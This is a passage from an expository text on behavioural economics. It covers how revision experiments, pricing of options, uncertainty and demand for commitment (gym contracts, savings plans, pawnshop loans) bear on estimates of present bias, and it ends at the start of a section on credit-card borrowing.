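A revision design is an experiment in which people choose in advance and later get a chance to change their choice. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked employees to pick a snack for the following week, and about 50% picked a healthy one. When the snacks arrived, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20% picked a healthy one. Switches to unhealthy snacks far outnumbered switches to healthy ones.

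Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, did something similar with 389 grocery shoppers in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles. The shoppers had joined a free delivery programme and didn't know they were in an experiment. Each spent a budget on foods from a list of 20, for delivery a week later. The delivery person then surprised them with extra foods and let them exchange up to four items. They could have ordered any of the resulting combinations originally.

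Forty-six percent of these shoppers made at least one exchange. They ended up with fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Sadoff and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how much shoppers valued different kinds of food and rejected the hypothesis that these values were the same on both dates.

They also used the model to estimate whether the exchanges were good for people. For the median shopper who made exchanges, the changes reduced utility by about 5% when judged by the shopper's advance preferences, and raised it by about as much when judged by the shopper's preferences at delivery.

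### What a change of mind can prove

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that even if many people change their choices between the two dates, and most change in the same direction, they may all be time-consistent. In their model, a time-consistent person's tastes depend on circumstances, such as how hungry she is, which she may not know in advance. She therefore ranks the options in advance by their average utility across all possible circumstances, using the correct probabilities. On the day, she ranks them by their utility in her actual circumstances.

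Suppose an observer knows her full ranking in advance and the exact probability of each ranking she might have on the day. The options lie along a line, such as the share of the work to do first. On any given day she has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction, and she is never indifferent. The main theorem states that the observer can rule out a consistent person if and only if there are two options x and y such that

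she prefers x to y in advance, but y to x with probability 1 on the day.

The case of two options shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose that on the day she prefers x with probability q and y otherwise. Her choices show which option she prefers but not by how much. If y is better by 1 whenever she prefers it, and x is better by A whenever she prefers that, the average favours x as long as

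qA > 1 − q

A large enough A satisfies this, however small q is. Even if she chooses y on 99 days out of 100, an A of 100 explains why she chose x in advance. The theorem extends this to any finite number of options on a line, where one set of utilities has to explain every pair at once.

If the observer knows only parts of her rankings, a longer chain of preferences can also rule out consistency. In Strack and Taubinsky's example with four options, she prefers 4 to 2 and 1 to 3 in advance. On the day, she always prefers 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. No pair appears on both dates, but a consistent person would have to prefer 4 to 2, 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 4, which is circular. When the options don't lie on a line, the observer may also have to compare lotteries between them.

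Under the theorem, someone who chose an equal split of work in advance can be shown to be inconsistent only if she later revises it in the same direction every time. Doing less than half on most occasions isn't enough. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision study whose data meet this condition.

Read and van Leeuwen's snacks illustrate the problem. Suppose everyone has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day. The healthy snack is better by 5 if they feel gorged, and the unhealthy snack is better by 1 if they don't. Someone who doesn't know how she will feel chooses the healthy snack in advance, because 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 is positive.

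Suppose that 38% of people don't know how they will feel and 62% do. In advance, all of the first group and 20% of the second choose the healthy snack, which is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50% of people. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged choose it. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though everyone is consistent.

This story is contrived, since most people probably can't tell a week ahead whether they will feel gorged. But many other stories also fit, and a researcher would have to rule them all out to establish present bias from the choices alone. The food delivery result has the same problem. Sadoff and colleagues used a model that allows any option to be a person's favourite on some occasion, and Strack and Taubinsky prove that a consistent person could then always produce data like theirs. The rejection of consistent preferences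 therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how tastes fluctuate.

### One data set, many values of β

The same problem makes estimates of β unreliable. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a person who divides work equally in advance, but on the first working date does 45% of it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These figures roughly match those of Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger.

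Work may be harder on some dates than on others, for example because she is tired or busy. Let θ₁ and θ₂ measure how hard it is on the first and second dates. Strack and Taubinsky's formulas then amount to

log β = (κ − 1) · m − average of log(expected θ₂/θ₁)

Here m is the average of log(x/(1 − x)), which is about −0.2 in this example, and she forms the expectation on the first working date. The observer can't see the last term. The equal split in advance shows that work is equally hard on the two dates on average, but the average of the logarithm also depends on what she learns and when. The table gives the β that fits the same data under different assumptions:

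| What she learns on the first working date | β if κ = 2 | β if κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard both dates are, when they vary independently and equally | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard the second date is, having already known about the first | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard the first date is, which tells her nothing about the second | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard the first date is, when the second varies with it half as strongly | 0.56 | 0.15 |
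| How hard the first date is, when the second varies with it one and a half times as strongly | 1.53 | 8.17 |

The usual estimates correspond to the first row. To see why the others differ, suppose that most dates are fairly easy and a few are very hard, so that a typical date is easier than the average. If she learns only about the first date, she usually finds it easier than she expects the second to be, so without present bias she would usually do more than half the work at once. Since she does less, the observer infers a stronger bias, as in the third row. In the last row, an easy first date suggests that the second will be even easier. A consistent person would then usually postpone much of the work, so someone who postpones only a little appears to give the future extra weight.

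The choices don't rule out a β of 8.17, though that value would be absurd for any real person. Strack and Taubinsky use actual data from Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger to calculate that β could lie anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12 if the difficulty of work varies on both dates. They get this range after discarding the most extreme 20% of individual estimates.

Two studies cast doubt on the reply that people's tastes might not fluctuate much. If differences in β caused most changes of mind, the same people should change their minds in the same way each time. But in the food-delivery study, the correlation between one occasion and the next was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explain about 4–11% of the variation. In the work experiment, they explain at most 2%.

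A better reply is that in most studies people switch towards whatever is more immediately gratifying, which Strack and Taubinsky agree is unlikely to be a coincidence. Fluctuating tastes can explain the results for snacks, groceries and transcription, but only with a different explanation for each, while present bias explains all three in the same way. The experiments are thus reasonable evidence that present bias exists, but much weaker evidence about how large it is.

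### Pricing the options

Strack and Taubinsky's theorem depends on the observer not knowing how strongly a person prefers one option to another. They propose asking her, both in advance and on the day, how much she would pay for her preferred option, with the payment made well after both choices. If money at that later date is worth the same to her whatever happens on the day, and she is consistent, the amount she would pay in advance must equal the average of the amounts she would pay on the day.

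Suppose in advance she would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 0.2 chance that she would pay $5 to get the healthy snack instead, and a 0.8 chance that she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy one instead. On average, she would then pay 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 for the healthy snack. She isn't consistent, because this is less than $1, even though her choices alone would fit the story about feeling gorged. The fall in price doesn't give β directly, because it also depends on how much of the difference between the snacks is immediate taste and how much is later health.

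For work, the calculation is simpler. In advance, β discounts the effort and the later wage equally, so she asks for $10 to do a task that is as unpleasant to her as losing $10. On the day, the effort counts in full but β still discounts the wage, so she asks for $10/β, or about $12 with Augenblick and Rabin's β of 0.83. Their experiment used this kind of comparison, and Strack and Taubinsky consider the necessary assumptions plausible there. This makes 0.83 more credible than the estimates from dividing work between two nearby dates.

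Money is a poor test of present bias when people choose when to receive it. Here the payment date is the same for both choices, and money is only the unit of measurement. The sums must be small, so that each extra dollar is worth about the same, and nothing the person learns between the two choices should change how much she will need the money. If she loses her job in between, she will value the money more when she makes the second choice. Work due in a year could be the unit instead, since a week's news rarely changes how unpleasant it will be.

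### Uncertain futures and imperfect foresight

People may also prefer immediate rewards because delayed ones might never arrive. Suppose the woman in the opening example doesn't mind waiting, but each day there is a risk h that the offer collapses. The chance that it survives for d days is e^(−hd), so if she knew h she would discount exponentially. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that not knowing it can produce a hyperbola. If she thinks that h follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of survival is

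∫₀^∞ e^(−hd) · (1/k)e^(−h/k) dh = 1/(1 + kd)

With k = 1, this is her discount function in the opening example, so on day 0 she prefers the $110. By day 30 the offer has still survived, which suggests that the risk is low. Her new estimate of the average risk is 1/31, and $110 tomorrow is worth 110 × 31/32, or about $106.60, so she waits as planned. If a stranger offered her $100 now or $110 tomorrow, she would take the $100, because she has learned nothing about the stranger.

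Uncertain risk can therefore explain why people's choices on a single day look hyperbolic, but not why they abandon a plan while the offer still stands. In Halevy's experiment, 15 of the 117 students fitted this explanation, since their patience varied with the delay but they kept to their answers. About half were more patient about the later payments and half were less patient. Halevy suggests that some didn't trust the experimenter at first, and that others expected to miss more classes towards the end of term. Someone like this wants the larger reward, and an adviser could help most by making that reward more certain.

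Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider a person who is perfectly patient but can't see the future clearly. When she imagines an experience d days away, she forms an impression s of its value, which is right on average but has an error whose variance grows in proportion to d. She combines this impression with what she knows about such experiences in general, whose average value is μ. Her best estimate is

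μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αd)

where α is the variance of the error per day of delay divided by the variance of the true values. The further away the experience is, the less she trusts her impression. If μ is zero, her average estimate is the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + αd), which is the standard hyperbola.

With α = 1 and two experiences worth 100 and 110 to her, her average estimates match the values in the opening table. She tends to prefer the 110 in advance and the 100 when it is at hand, as a naive hyperbolic discounter does. But she has no reason to restrict her later choices, because she will see more clearly by then. Neither choice shows impatience. She would want the 110 on both dates if she saw it clearly, so she needs better information.

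Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver approaching a pothole. Swerving would lower her utility by 2 and hitting the pothole would lower it by 4, but most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1. She can barely see this one from a distance, so on average she estimates the loss at only 1.3. She drives on and hits it. An observer who assumed that she saw the pothole clearly would wrongly conclude that she cared little about the future.

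Unlike present bias, this theory predicts that people will discount less when they know the subject well or have more time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite a parallel from an experiment with monkeys, which acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly discounted at all in a similar task that resembled foraging.

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that delayed payments are also hard to value because the calculation is complicated. They gave people tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern. The pattern was stronger among people who were unsure of their answers or answered inconsistently. This is a serious problem for experiments that infer a discount function from sums of money at different delays, because calculation errors may produce some of the curve. An adviser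 who treated these errors as a preference would repeat them when choosing for the person.

### When patience itself changes

A person's discount factor may also vary at random. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), a borrower draws a new discount factor each period and knows in advance that this will happen. Suppose that each day the woman's discount factor for the next day is 0.98 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. If she has to choose on day 0, she uses the average, 0.954. The $110 is then worth $104.94 on day 30, so she chooses it over the $100. If she can wait until day 30 to decide, she takes the $100 one time in five, when the $110 is worth only $93.50 to her.

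She planned for this apparent preference reversal and approves of it. Being able to decide on day 30 is worth 0.8 × 107.80 + 0.2 × 100 = $106.24 to her, more than either fixed choice. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, tracked people's plans over several dates and found widespread reversals together with a demand for flexibility. They conclude that something besides impatience and present bias affects such choices.

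Chatterjee and Garrett point out that a fully naive present-biased borrower is an extreme case of their model, in which she is certain she will be patient and never is. The two theories can therefore predict the same behaviour but differ on what would be good for the borrower. On the usual view, present-biased people borrow too much and repay too late. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, the borrower has a single set of consistent preferences and, judged by those preferences, often consumes too late. If her beliefs about her own patience are correct, a regulator who faces the same constraints as the lenders can't improve on the contract she gets.

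Random patience also makes pricing options in later money less reliable as a remedy, because it changes what that money is worth on the day. Suppose a consistent person's discount factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. In advance, she asks for 1/0.75, or about $1.33, for work that is as bad for her as losing $1 on the day. On the day, she asks for $2 or $1, an average of $1.50. An observer would calculate a β of 1.33/1.50, or 0.89, although she has no present bias. But her patience has to vary a lot to have much effect. With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.85, the calculated β would be above 0.99.

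A person's stated patience can fall because she has become less patient or because she has become poorer. Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, cite studies in which people with less money appeared more impatient when they chose between sums of money, but not when they chose between dates for doing work. To separate the two causes, they also look at spending. Someone who becomes less patient spends more now, while someone who becomes poorer spends the same or less.

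For example, suppose a person with logarithmic utility spreads a lifetime income of 100 over two periods, with no interest and a discount factor of γ. She spends 100/(1 + γ) in the first period, which is about 53 if γ is 0.9. If γ falls to 0.6, she spends about 63. If γ stays at 0.9 but her income falls to 80, she spends about 42.

Molnar and colleagues apply this test to the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. They compare households that felt the earthquake but suffered no damage with households that felt nothing at similar distances from the epicentre, leaving out those without enough savings to spend more. The households that felt the earthquake gave less patient answers in a survey and raised their spending on non-durable goods by about 11%, or €175 a month. Their incomes changed in the same way as the comparison group's, which suggests that they had become less patient rather than poorer.

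The effect lasted for at least three years, and the households paid for the extra spending out of their savings. A fear of dying sooner can't easily explain it, because a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy would have to halve for that. Molnar and colleagues think stress is the most likely cause, although they acknowledge that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. A lasting change like this is not present bias, because it follows an event that people could not have planned for. But an experiment that questioned the same households before and after the earthquake might have recorded the change as time inconsistency.

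### Which observations separate the explanations

Costly temptation can also produce many of these choices, and, as Gul and Pesendorfer showed, no finite set of choices may separate it from changing preferences. For the other explanations, the following observations help:

| Observation | What it separates |
|---|---|
| She chooses between the same dated payments in advance and again at the time, and nothing else has changed | Present bias, which can make her switch, from an uncertain risk, which leaves her plan intact |
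| She chooses between dates for work as well as for money | Present bias, which affects both, from a shortage of cash, which mainly affects money |
| She prices the options in distant money, in advance and on many later days | Present bias, which shifts the average price, from fluctuating tastes, which don't |
| She gets more experience or more time to think | Noisy foresight, which should improve, from present bias, which need not change |
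| She does similar calculations with no delay involved | Errors caused by complexity, which remain, from discounting, which can't play a part |
| Her spending changes after her stated patience falls | Greater impatience, which raises spending, from lower income, which doesn't |
| She says in advance whether she wants to keep her options open | Varying tastes or patience, which make flexibility valuable, from foreseen present bias, which can make it harmful; a naive planner may also want flexibility |

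## What demand for commitment shows

A person who notices that her preferences at different dates conflict may restrict her later choices before any observer finds the conflict. She may ask her bank to refuse her withdrawals, or sign a contract that fines her for missing the gym. Either choice suggests that she expects to want something later that she doesn't want now. A person whose ranking of the options stays the same has no such reason to pay for a restriction. She can ignore an option she doesn't want, so she gains nothing by removing it, and removing one she might want makes her worse off.

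Economists have therefore often treated demand for commitment as direct evidence of time inconsistency. Experiments have since confirmed that many people accept commitments, but have also shown that people accept and refuse them for reasons other than time inconsistency.

### What binding oneself is worth

In the gym example, with weights 1/(1+t), the sophisticated planner values joining and exercising at 1 but doesn't join, because she foresees that she would go home. A contract requiring her to exercise would raise her discounted utility from 0 to 1, so she would give up to 1 unit of immediate utility for it.

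A naive planner would pay nothing for the same contract, because she already expects to exercise, yet it would help her more. Without it she joins and then goes home, for a payoff of −1. With it her payoff would be 1, so she would gain 2 by the preferences she has when she joins. A consistent person would also pay nothing, but would gain nothing from the contract. The price someone will pay reflects the conflict she expects, which may be much smaller than the conflict she will have.

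Uncertainty about the future makes the contract less valuable even to the sophisticated planner. Suppose that with probability q she will be ill on the day, and that exercising while ill has a utility of −40 instead of −16, with the same later benefit. If the contract allows no exceptions, joining under it is worth

−1 − (1 − q) · 16/2 − q · 40/2 + 30/3 = 1 − 12q

The contract is worth 0.4 if the chance of illness is 5%, and nothing if the chance is one in twelve. She would then refuse the contract, even though her self-control is no better than before.

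A fine gives her more flexibility. At the door she prefers going home by 1 unit, so an immediate fine of just over 1 makes her exercise when she is well but lets her pay and go home when she is ill. Joining is then worth about 1 − 2.5q, which stays positive until the chance of illness reaches 40%. But the fine works only if it is large enough, so she has to know in advance how strongly she will want to go home.

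### Why people rarely bind themselves

Strotz's examples of commitment included insurance policies and Christmas Clubs, savings schemes that people used despite their low returns. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. He asked why people didn't bind themselves more often, and answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will also pay to keep their options open.

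Laibson worked out how much this answer explains in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015). He considers only pure commitments, which bring no other benefit, such as a lower tax bill, and says that very few have appeared on the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students.

In his model, someone has to do a task once, such as enrolling in a pension plan. The effort costs her $20 on average, but the cost varies randomly from day to day, and she learns each day's cost only on that day. Every day of delay costs her another $5. Her β is 0.7 and her δ is 1. Before the first day, she can commit to doing the task that day whatever it costs, or leave the date open.

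If she leaves it open, she will do the task on the first day when the effort costs less than β times the expected cost of waiting. Because β is below 1, she will wait too long by the standards she has in advance. Laibson's formulas give these expected totals for effort and delay together:

| Range of the daily effort cost | Bound to the first day | Free, if she expects a β of 0.7 | Free, if she expects a β of 0.85 |
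|---|---|---|---|
| $15 to $25 | $20.00 | $23.07 | $20.72 |
| $0 to $40 | $20.00 | $15.97 | $15.23 |

When the cost varies little, she gains little by waiting for a good day, and a binding deadline saves her about $3. When it varies a lot, she is better off keeping the chance to wait for a low-cost day, even though she knows that she will procrastinate. Partial naivety weakens demand further. If her β is 0.7 but she expects it to be 0.85, she thinks the deadline will save her only 72 cents when the cost varies little. Laibson roughly estimates that setting up and enforcing such a contract costs $5, which is more than either saving.

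These figures depend on the task and on the assumption that every cost in the range is equally likely. Laibson accepts that people would commit under other reasonable assumptions, especially if commitment were free. But his calculation shows that people who don't commit may still be inconsistent.

### What commitments have done for people

When experimenters offer commitments for free, a sizeable minority of people usually accept. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) collects results from many such studies.

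In 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported on a savings account in the Philippines that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a chosen date or amount. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% of the people offered it opened one, and savings rose by 81% on average. Half of those who opened one never made another deposit. Six of 62 clients who had chosen an amount reached it within a year.

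Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted. The offer raised the quit rate by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed up failed the test and lost 277 pesos on average.

Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan offered data-entry workers a contract that halved their pay on any day they missed a target they had set themselves, with no bonus for meeting it. Workers chose the contract 36% of the time, and when they did, they met the target 97% of the time. The penalty was large and the workers set cautious targets, which probably explains why they so rarely missed them.

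Frank Schilbach offered men in India a choice between a guaranteed payment and one that depended on passing a breath test for alcohol. About half chose the conditional payment when it cost them nothing, and about a third chose it when it cost them money. They passed the test 63% of the time, and the incentives reduced heavy daytime drinking.

John's own experiment involved 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Everyone got a personal savings plan, with a goal and a schedule of deposits, and an ordinary account containing 100 pesos. Half of them could then make the plan binding by agreeing to deposit a fixed amount every week or two and to pay a penalty to charity if they stopped. They set the penalty themselves when they signed. Another quarter could open an account like the one Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had studied.

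Twenty-seven percent of those offered the binding plan accepted it. Average bank savings rose by 429 pesos among everyone offered the plan, compared with 148 pesos among those offered the account that only blocked withdrawals. But 55% of the people who accepted the binding plan failed to keep to it and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Over half of them failed immediately after opening the account, so most of those who paid a penalty had saved almost nothing.

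John's explanation is that many clients knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so chose penalties that were too small. Suppose that saving 100 pesos in a given week will bring a later benefit worth 150. When that week comes, someone with β = 0.5 values the benefit at 75, so only a penalty above 25 will make her save. If she expects her β to be 0.6, she thinks she will value the benefit at 90 and that a penalty of just over 10 will be enough. She signs a contract with that penalty, fails to save and loses the money. A fully naive person would expect to save anyway and wouldn't sign. A person who knew she needed a very large penalty might not sign either, because she would also have to pay it if she lost her income and couldn't save.

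Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. This pattern counts against bad luck as the main reason people stopped, because random misfortunes should have interrupted plans at every stage. People who scored as more aware of their own inconsistency on John's measure were less likely to accept the plan, and those who did accept it chose higher penalties. This fits her explanation, although the measure is indirect because it combines people's hypothetical choices with how tempted they said they felt.

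### Committing to more exercise and to less

If people accept commitments because they foresee a particular conflict, they should accept only commitments that push in one direction. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked each member to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. A consistent person has nothing to gain from the condition. The researchers also offered $80 for visiting *fewer* than 12 times, and in the first two rounds they repeated both offers with thresholds of 8 and 16.

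| Threshold | Accepted the condition "at least" | Accepted the condition "fewer than" | Share of those who accepted "at least" who also accepted "fewer than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Some people were offered a condition of going at least 12 times and one of going fewer than 12, and those who accepted either were more likely than others to accept the opposite one. Nobody can need both, so the left-hand column is weaker evidence that people know they exercise too little than it would seem on its own.

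Carrera and colleagues conclude that many members misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or tended to say yes to offers. Even unbiased mistakes inflate demand for something few people want. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10% of the time, 14% will accept it (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). People especially prone to such mistakes will tend to accept both kinds of contract, which explains why those who accept one often accept the other.

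The researchers checked several other explanations. Members who expected more visits thought they were more likely to meet the "at least" condition and less likely to meet the "fewer than" condition, so members weren't confusing the two contracts. Few failed the attention checks. Members who expected to exceed the "fewer than" threshold by several visits accepted those contracts nearly as often as members who expected to stay below it, so acceptance wasn't limited to people who expected to meet the condition anyway.

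Another part of the experiment supports the same conclusion. In the last two rounds, a random half of the members saw a graph of their own past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This made their forecasts more realistic. It also made them less likely to accept the "at least" contracts, by about 8 percentage points compared with an average of 52% among members who hadn't received the information. If awareness of present bias were the main reason for accepting these contracts, the information should have increased acceptance.

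Uncertainty can explain this. Someone who realises that she is more biased than she thought also realises that she is more likely to miss the target and lose the $80. Carrera and colleagues calculate that it takes little uncertainty to make commitment unattractive. Suppose a person decides once whether to go, and the effort of going is equally likely to take any value within a range that starts at zero. If she expects a β of 0.8 or more, and the effort outweighs the benefit at least 20% of the time, no penalty is worth accepting.

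### Pricing a change in one's own behaviour

Carrera and colleagues also measured perceived present bias in a way that doesn't depend on whether people accept or refuse a contract. They asked members how often they would visit if they earned a given amount per visit, from $1 to $12, and how large a guaranteed payment they would value as much as that offer.

Suppose a member expects to visit 12 times at $2 a visit and 13 times at $3. The higher rate brings her an extra $12 for the visits she would have made anyway. She also expects to make one more visit, which wasn't worth the effort at $2 but is at $3. After subtracting the effort, a consistent person gains between nothing and $1 from that visit, or about 50 cents, so she should value the increase at about $12.50. If the member values it at $14, the remaining $1.50 is what she would pay to change her own behaviour, which Carrera and colleagues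 call the behaviour-change premium.

In general, let n(p) be the number of visits she expects at a rate of p dollars, and w(p) the certain sum that she considers as good as that rate. For an increase of Δ dollars, the premium per dollar is

[w(p + Δ) − w(p)]/Δ − [n(p) + n(p + Δ)]/2

The first part is what she would pay, and the second is what a consistent person with the same forecasts would pay. The formula is a good approximation when the increase is fairly small.

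Present bias makes the premium positive for anyone who foresees it. Let b be the later benefit of a visit in dollars, and β̂ the β a person expects to have. She expects to go whenever the effort costs less than β̂(b + p). A visit she is just barely willing to make therefore takes β̂(b + p) of effort and brings b + p later. When she considers that visit in advance, β reduces the effort and the benefit by the same proportion, so she values the visit at (1 − β̂)(b + p) and would pay to make herself go. For a consistent or fully naive person, β̂ is 1 and the premium is zero.

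Members' premiums averaged $1.20 for each dollar added to the rate. This average excludes the step from nothing to $1, where some people may have overstated their interest out of politeness. Members expected each extra dollar to bring about 0.67 more visits, so they valued an extra visit by their future selves at about $1.80. The information about past attendance, which lowered demand for the contracts, raised the premium.

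Mistakes matter less here because people can price an offer too low as well as too high, so the errors should roughly cancel out in a large group, though not for a single person. About a third of the individual estimates were negative, which would mean that the person wanted to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues think these are mostly errors.

Comparing the forecasts with actual visits gives the true β as well as the expected one, β̂. Without payment, members expected to make 11.5 visits in the four weeks and made 7.2. When paid $7 a visit, they expected to make 17.7 and made 13.3. Carrera and colleagues attribute these gaps to the difference between β̂ and β, and use the premium to estimate β̂. They find an average β of 0.55, an average β̂ of 0.84 and a later benefit of $9.66 per visit. Members therefore foresaw about 36% of their present bias, which is (1 − 0.84)/(1 − 0.55).

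A β of 0.55 implies much stronger present bias than the 0.83 that Augenblick and Rabin found for transcription work. The estimate would be too low if members overestimated their visits for some other reason, such as forgetting how busy they would be. Carrera and colleagues reply that the information they gave members lowered β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 but barely changed the estimates of β and the later benefit. If the forecasts had been wrong about something other than present bias, correcting them should have shifted those estimates too. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of causes.

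When the researchers assigned the 12-visit exercise contract at random, it added about 3.5 visits for members who had wanted it and about 4 for members who hadn't. But 35% of those who had wanted it missed the target and got nothing.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that, by the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1, accepting a contract made people worse off by an average of $7.91 for the 8-visit target, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16. For the 12-visit contract, their figures imply that the extra exercise was worth only about $2.50 more than the effort it took, while members lost about $21 on average by missing the target. Paying everyone $1.90 per visit would have raised attendance as much overall as the contract did, with more than three times the net benefit from exercise. This is because the payment would have encouraged everyone a little every day, instead of pushing some people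 hard near the deadline.

### Imposed and chosen repayment schedules

The gym study concerns people who accepted commitments that harmed them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at pawnshops in Mexico City in which people refused a restriction that would have saved them money.

A borrower leaves gold jewellery at the pawnshop and gets 70% of its value in cash, at 7% interest a month. Under the usual contract, she can repay whenever she likes within 90 days, plus a short grace period. If she doesn't, she loses the gold and anything she has already paid. This happened with 44% of loans. The researchers designed an alternative with three equal monthly payments and a 2% fee on any late payment. In 2012, a computer randomly chose each day whether a branch would offer only the usual contract, only the monthly one, or a choice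 between them.

Imposing the monthly contract reduced the average cost of a loan by 183 pesos, or 19%, and the share of borrowers who lost their gold by 7.7 percentage points. Only 11% of borrowers chose the monthly contract when it was optional.

The monthly contract saved money, on average, for the 89% of borrowers who would refuse it if given a choice. Branches that imposed the contract and branches that offered a choice differed only in how they treated these borrowers. Compared with borrowers who could get only the usual contract, those who had a choice saved 12 pesos on average, and those who had the monthly contract imposed on them saved 183. The difference of 171 pesos comes entirely from the 89%, so they saved about 171/0.89, or 192 pesos each. This assumes that the contract has the same effect whether or not a person chooses it. The estimate for the 11% who chose it, 112 pesos,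 is too imprecise to establish whether they gained more or less than the others.

Overconfidence is a plausible reason for refusing the monthly contract. Borrowers put their chance of recovering the gold at 92% on average, when it was little more than half, and 72% were certain of recovering it. Among borrowers who would refuse the contract, the savings from it were concentrated in those who were certain, but the difference from less confident borrowers was not quite statistically significant. Certainty also didn't predict who would choose the contract.

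Present bias didn't predict it either, but the researchers measured present bias with hypothetical questions about money, which are a weak test. Ordinary impatience is an unlikely explanation, since a borrower would have to discount the future at over 1,000% a year to prefer the usual contract for that reason. DiTraglia and colleagues also stress that a cheaper loan isn't necessarily better for the borrower, who may have found the deadlines stressful or needed the cash for something else.

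### What an observer can infer

Someone who accepts a commitment may foresee a conflict between her present and later preferences. Or she may have misjudged the offer, wanted to please the person making it, or wanted to keep her savings out of reach of relatives. Someone with the unchanging temptation preferences that Gul and Pesendorfer describe would also pay to remove an option, without expecting to change her mind.

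Filtering out the obvious mistakes isn't enough. Carrera and colleagues found that members who accepted a contract for more visits and refused the one for fewer had behaviour-change premiums no higher than other people's. Requiring people to risk or pay their own money is a better filter. In the studies Carrera and colleagues surveyed, 47% of people on average accepted a penalty contract when the experimenters supplied the money at stake, but only 22% did when they had to risk their own. In the work experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 59% accepted a free commitment although only 33% had made present-biased choices, and demand fell sharply when commitment had even a small price.

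Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan found that workers who chose the penalty contract tended to be those whose work showed signs of time inconsistency, but only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly. A person who keeps renewing a commitment at her own expense is therefore much better evidence of a conflict than one who signs up once for free.

The size of the penalty a person chooses can indicate something about the β she expects, but not about her actual β. In the savings example, someone who chooses a penalty of just over 10 pesos seems to expect a β of about 0.6. If she then fails to save even though nothing unexpected has happened, her actual β was probably lower than she expected.

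Refusal of commitment is even harder to interpret. The person may be consistent or naive, or she may know that she is biased but value flexibility more than commitment. An adviser who assumed that people who refuse need no help would have let most of the pawnshop borrowers pay more than necessary.

The fact that someone is restricted also does not show that she asked to be. Laibson (2018) points out in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that people may join organisations that restrict them simply because past members have done well there, so even a naive person can end up bound. For example, an employer's pension plan that makes early withdrawals difficult may protect the savings of employees who never thought about their self-control when they took the job.

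## Inferring patience from credit cards and retirement savings

Many American households borrow on credit cards at high interest while saving substantial amounts for retirement. They seem to care little about the future when they borrow but a great deal when they save. Economists have used this combination to estimate β and δ from decisions with much larger stakes than those in experiments, but they have to model everything else that affects a household's finances.

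### Two discount rates for one household

*A Debt Puzzle* (Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman, 2001) starts from survey data. In 1995 about 80% of US households had a credit card, and 63% of those had carried over an unpaid balance the last time they paid their bill. They reported owing $1,715 on average, but banks' figures implied over $4,500. Because people under-report their card debt so badly, the paper tries to explain how many households borrow, not how much. The interest rate on this debt was about 14% a year after inflation. Yet the median household headed by someone in their fifties had net wealth of about $149,000, not counting Social Security or traditional pensions.

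An observer who assumes exponential discounting can work out a household's discount rate from its borrowing. If it borrows at an interest rate r and hasn't reached its credit limit, then approximately

discount rate = r − θg + θ²v/2

Here g is the growth the household expects in its consumption over the next year, v is the variance of that growth, and θ is its dislike of uneven consumption, as in the comparison of naive and sophisticated savers. A household that expects to be richer soon has a reason to borrow even if it is patient, so the second term lowers the estimate of its impatience. Uncertainty is a reason to avoid debt, so a household that borrows anyway must be more impatient, and the third term raises the estimate.

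For a typical household headed by a 45-year-old, Laibson and colleagues set r at 0.14, g at 0, θ at 2 and v at 0.025. The discount rate is then 0.14 + 0.05, or 19% a year. Even with assumptions chosen to make it as low as possible, it stays above 12%. In their full simulations, a rate of about 18% matches the borrowing, but a rate of only about 5% matches the retirement wealth. A benefit of $1 in 30 years is worth 23 cents today at 5%, but less than one cent at 18%.

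### A simulated life

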